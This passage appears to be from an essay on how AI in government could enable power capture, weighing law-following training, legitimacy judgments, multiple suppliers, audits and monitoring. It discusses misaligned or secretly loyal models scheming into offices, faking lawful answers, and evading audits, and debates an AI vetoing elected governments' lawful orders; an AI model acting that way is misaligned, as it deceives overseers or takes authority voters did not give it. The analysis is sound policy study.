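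Norway is a counterexample, since it became rich from oil and remained a democracy. It already had strong institutions when it found the oil, which suggests that such institutions can last even when a state no longer needs taxpayers. Voting rights do not depend on work either, and parties compete hard for pensioners' votes. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that citizens' deliberate control over the state also weakens once the state no longer relies on them, because strikes lose their force and AI gives the state more influence over what people think. That is plausible, but they argue from incentives and have no case of it happening.

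The paper's argument from competition also works better for companies than for states. A firm that keeps human staff while its rivals automate may go bankrupt. A country that keeps human judges would have slower and more expensive courts, and it might fall behind rivals in trade or war, but it would not go out of business. People might also keep an income through shares or public payments. The paper allows for this, and uses the term "relative disempowerment" for cases where people stay well off but lose their share of economic influence.

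The paper contributes to the argument about AI mainly by explaining how the offices might become automated. If governments were already handing over the work to save money, a misaligned AI would not need to scheme its way into the offices.

### Teaching AI to follow the law

Forethought recommends, among other rules, that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help anyone break it. Developers would write this rule into the documents that describe how a model should behave and into their contracts with governments. A government cannot change such a contract on its own, but it can look for a supplier with fewer conditions.

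According to the paper, it is unclear what an AI should do when authorities disagree about what is legal. Leaders in the earlier cases often created such disagreements.

| Act | Legal position at the time | What a law-following AI would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Fujimori closes Congress, 1992 | Clearly unlawful | Refuse |
| Peru annuls Baruch Ivcher's citizenship, 1997 | Unlawful, but a judge rejected his challenge | Refuse at first, and perhaps comply after the judge's decision |
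| Venezuela's assembly replaces the electoral council, 1999 | Neither constitution allowed it, but the Supreme Court had put the assembly above both | Comply if it accepts the court's authority |
| Poland's prime minister refuses to print a ruling, 2016 | The government and the Constitutional Tribunal disagreed | Depends on whose view it follows |
| Hungary adds four seats to its Constitutional Court, 2011 | Lawful | Comply |

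A law-following AI would be most useful against leaders who lack the votes they need, such as Fujimori in 1992 or Poland's governing party after 2015. AI staff that refused every unlawful order would have forced both to find the votes or give up. Orbán had the votes, so the same staff would have carried out nearly everything he did.

An AI that follows the law could make matters worse after a capture, because the government then controls what the law is. Venezuela's highest court, the Supreme Tribunal, declared the acts of an elected National Assembly void, and an AI that followed the court would have treated the Assembly as powerless. A law-following AI might also have obstructed the repair of institutions in Hungary, where the Helsinki Committee considered the consultation on the 17th amendment unlawfully short.

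### Asking an AI to judge legitimacy

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, which sets out how the company wants the model to behave, says that Claude's support for checks and balances need not depend on the law requiring them. It notes that people who seized power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers, officials and employees, and that AI could remove this check by replacing them. Anthropic therefore asks Claude to see itself as one of those "many hands" and to refuse to help with such seizures of power, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people are gaining power by a fair process, whether the power remains subject to meaningful checks, and whether they are acting openly.

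This is the only one of these safeguards aimed directly at lawful capture. In Hungary, it would have given an AI reason to object to the changes of 2010 to 2013, because they removed checks even though parliament passed them properly. But it would have been much harder to apply at the time. Fidesz added four constitutional judges alongside a real increase in the court's work, and Magyar also ended the terms of sitting judges. Scheppele and the Helsinki Committee broadly agree about Orbán but disagree about how far Magyar's repairs may go.

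An AI that refused lawful orders from an elected government because it considered them illegitimate would have a veto that voters had not given it. One model working in many ministries could block a government's whole programme, and its developer would have influenced which orders it refused. A narrower role seems easier to defend, in which the AI declines to do the work, states its reasons openly and leaves humans free to do it themselves. That is roughly what a civil servant does by resigning. It would slow a leader down only while enough of the work still needed the AI or people who were unwilling to do it.

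Neither kind of training solves the problem of a misaligned AI, because a model can learn to give lawful-sounding answers without acquiring the aim behind them. The training also works better in some companies' models than in others, as Lynch and colleagues found in their simulation of a corrupt founder, so a leader could choose a more compliant model.

### Several suppliers and independent audits

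Using several suppliers helps only if their models check the same decisions. Suppose each of two suppliers has an independent 10 percent chance of providing a misaligned model. If one model runs the tax office and the other runs procurement, the chance that at least one office has a misaligned model is 19 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single supplier. The chance that both do is only 1 percent. If the models instead have to agree on every decision, a misaligned one cannot act alone, so the 1 percent figure matters most. The real figure would be higher, because companies train on similar data and may make the same mistakes.

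Forethought recommends several independent suppliers for military systems, mainly to guard against a developer who has made a model secretly loyal to somebody. The Emirates' 17 partners may not provide this protection. They share a platform on which ministries build agents, but one company's model does not necessarily review another's decisions.

Auditors look for hidden aims directly. Forethought wants them to have access to a model's internals, its training data and ideally the code that trained it, because a hidden loyalty is easier to find with records of how someone put it there. A misaligned AI may leave fewer such records, because nobody intended its aims. Auditors may also have weaker AI than the company they are checking. And if developers use one generation of models to build the next, a fault could spread to the new models before any government sees them.

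A system's behavior also has to be monitored over time, because much of the work that could help a leader take power, such as legal research or listing candidates for a vacancy, looks ordinary in a single session. Forethought therefore recommends that companies keep logs and review both patterns across many sessions and the role of the person who gave the instructions. Reviewing five hundred tenders together could reveal the biased marks in the procurement example, which can't be detected from a single tender.

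The Emirates plan something similar. An "Agent Control Tower" will oversee the government's agents, and both AI systems and human reviewers will audit it continuously, according to Faisal. The AI auditors would add little if they were copies of the model they were checking. The human reviewers would need to report to someone other than the government that owns the system. Venezuela's public auditor, the comptroller general, barred opposition candidates from elections after Chávez's side gained control of the office.
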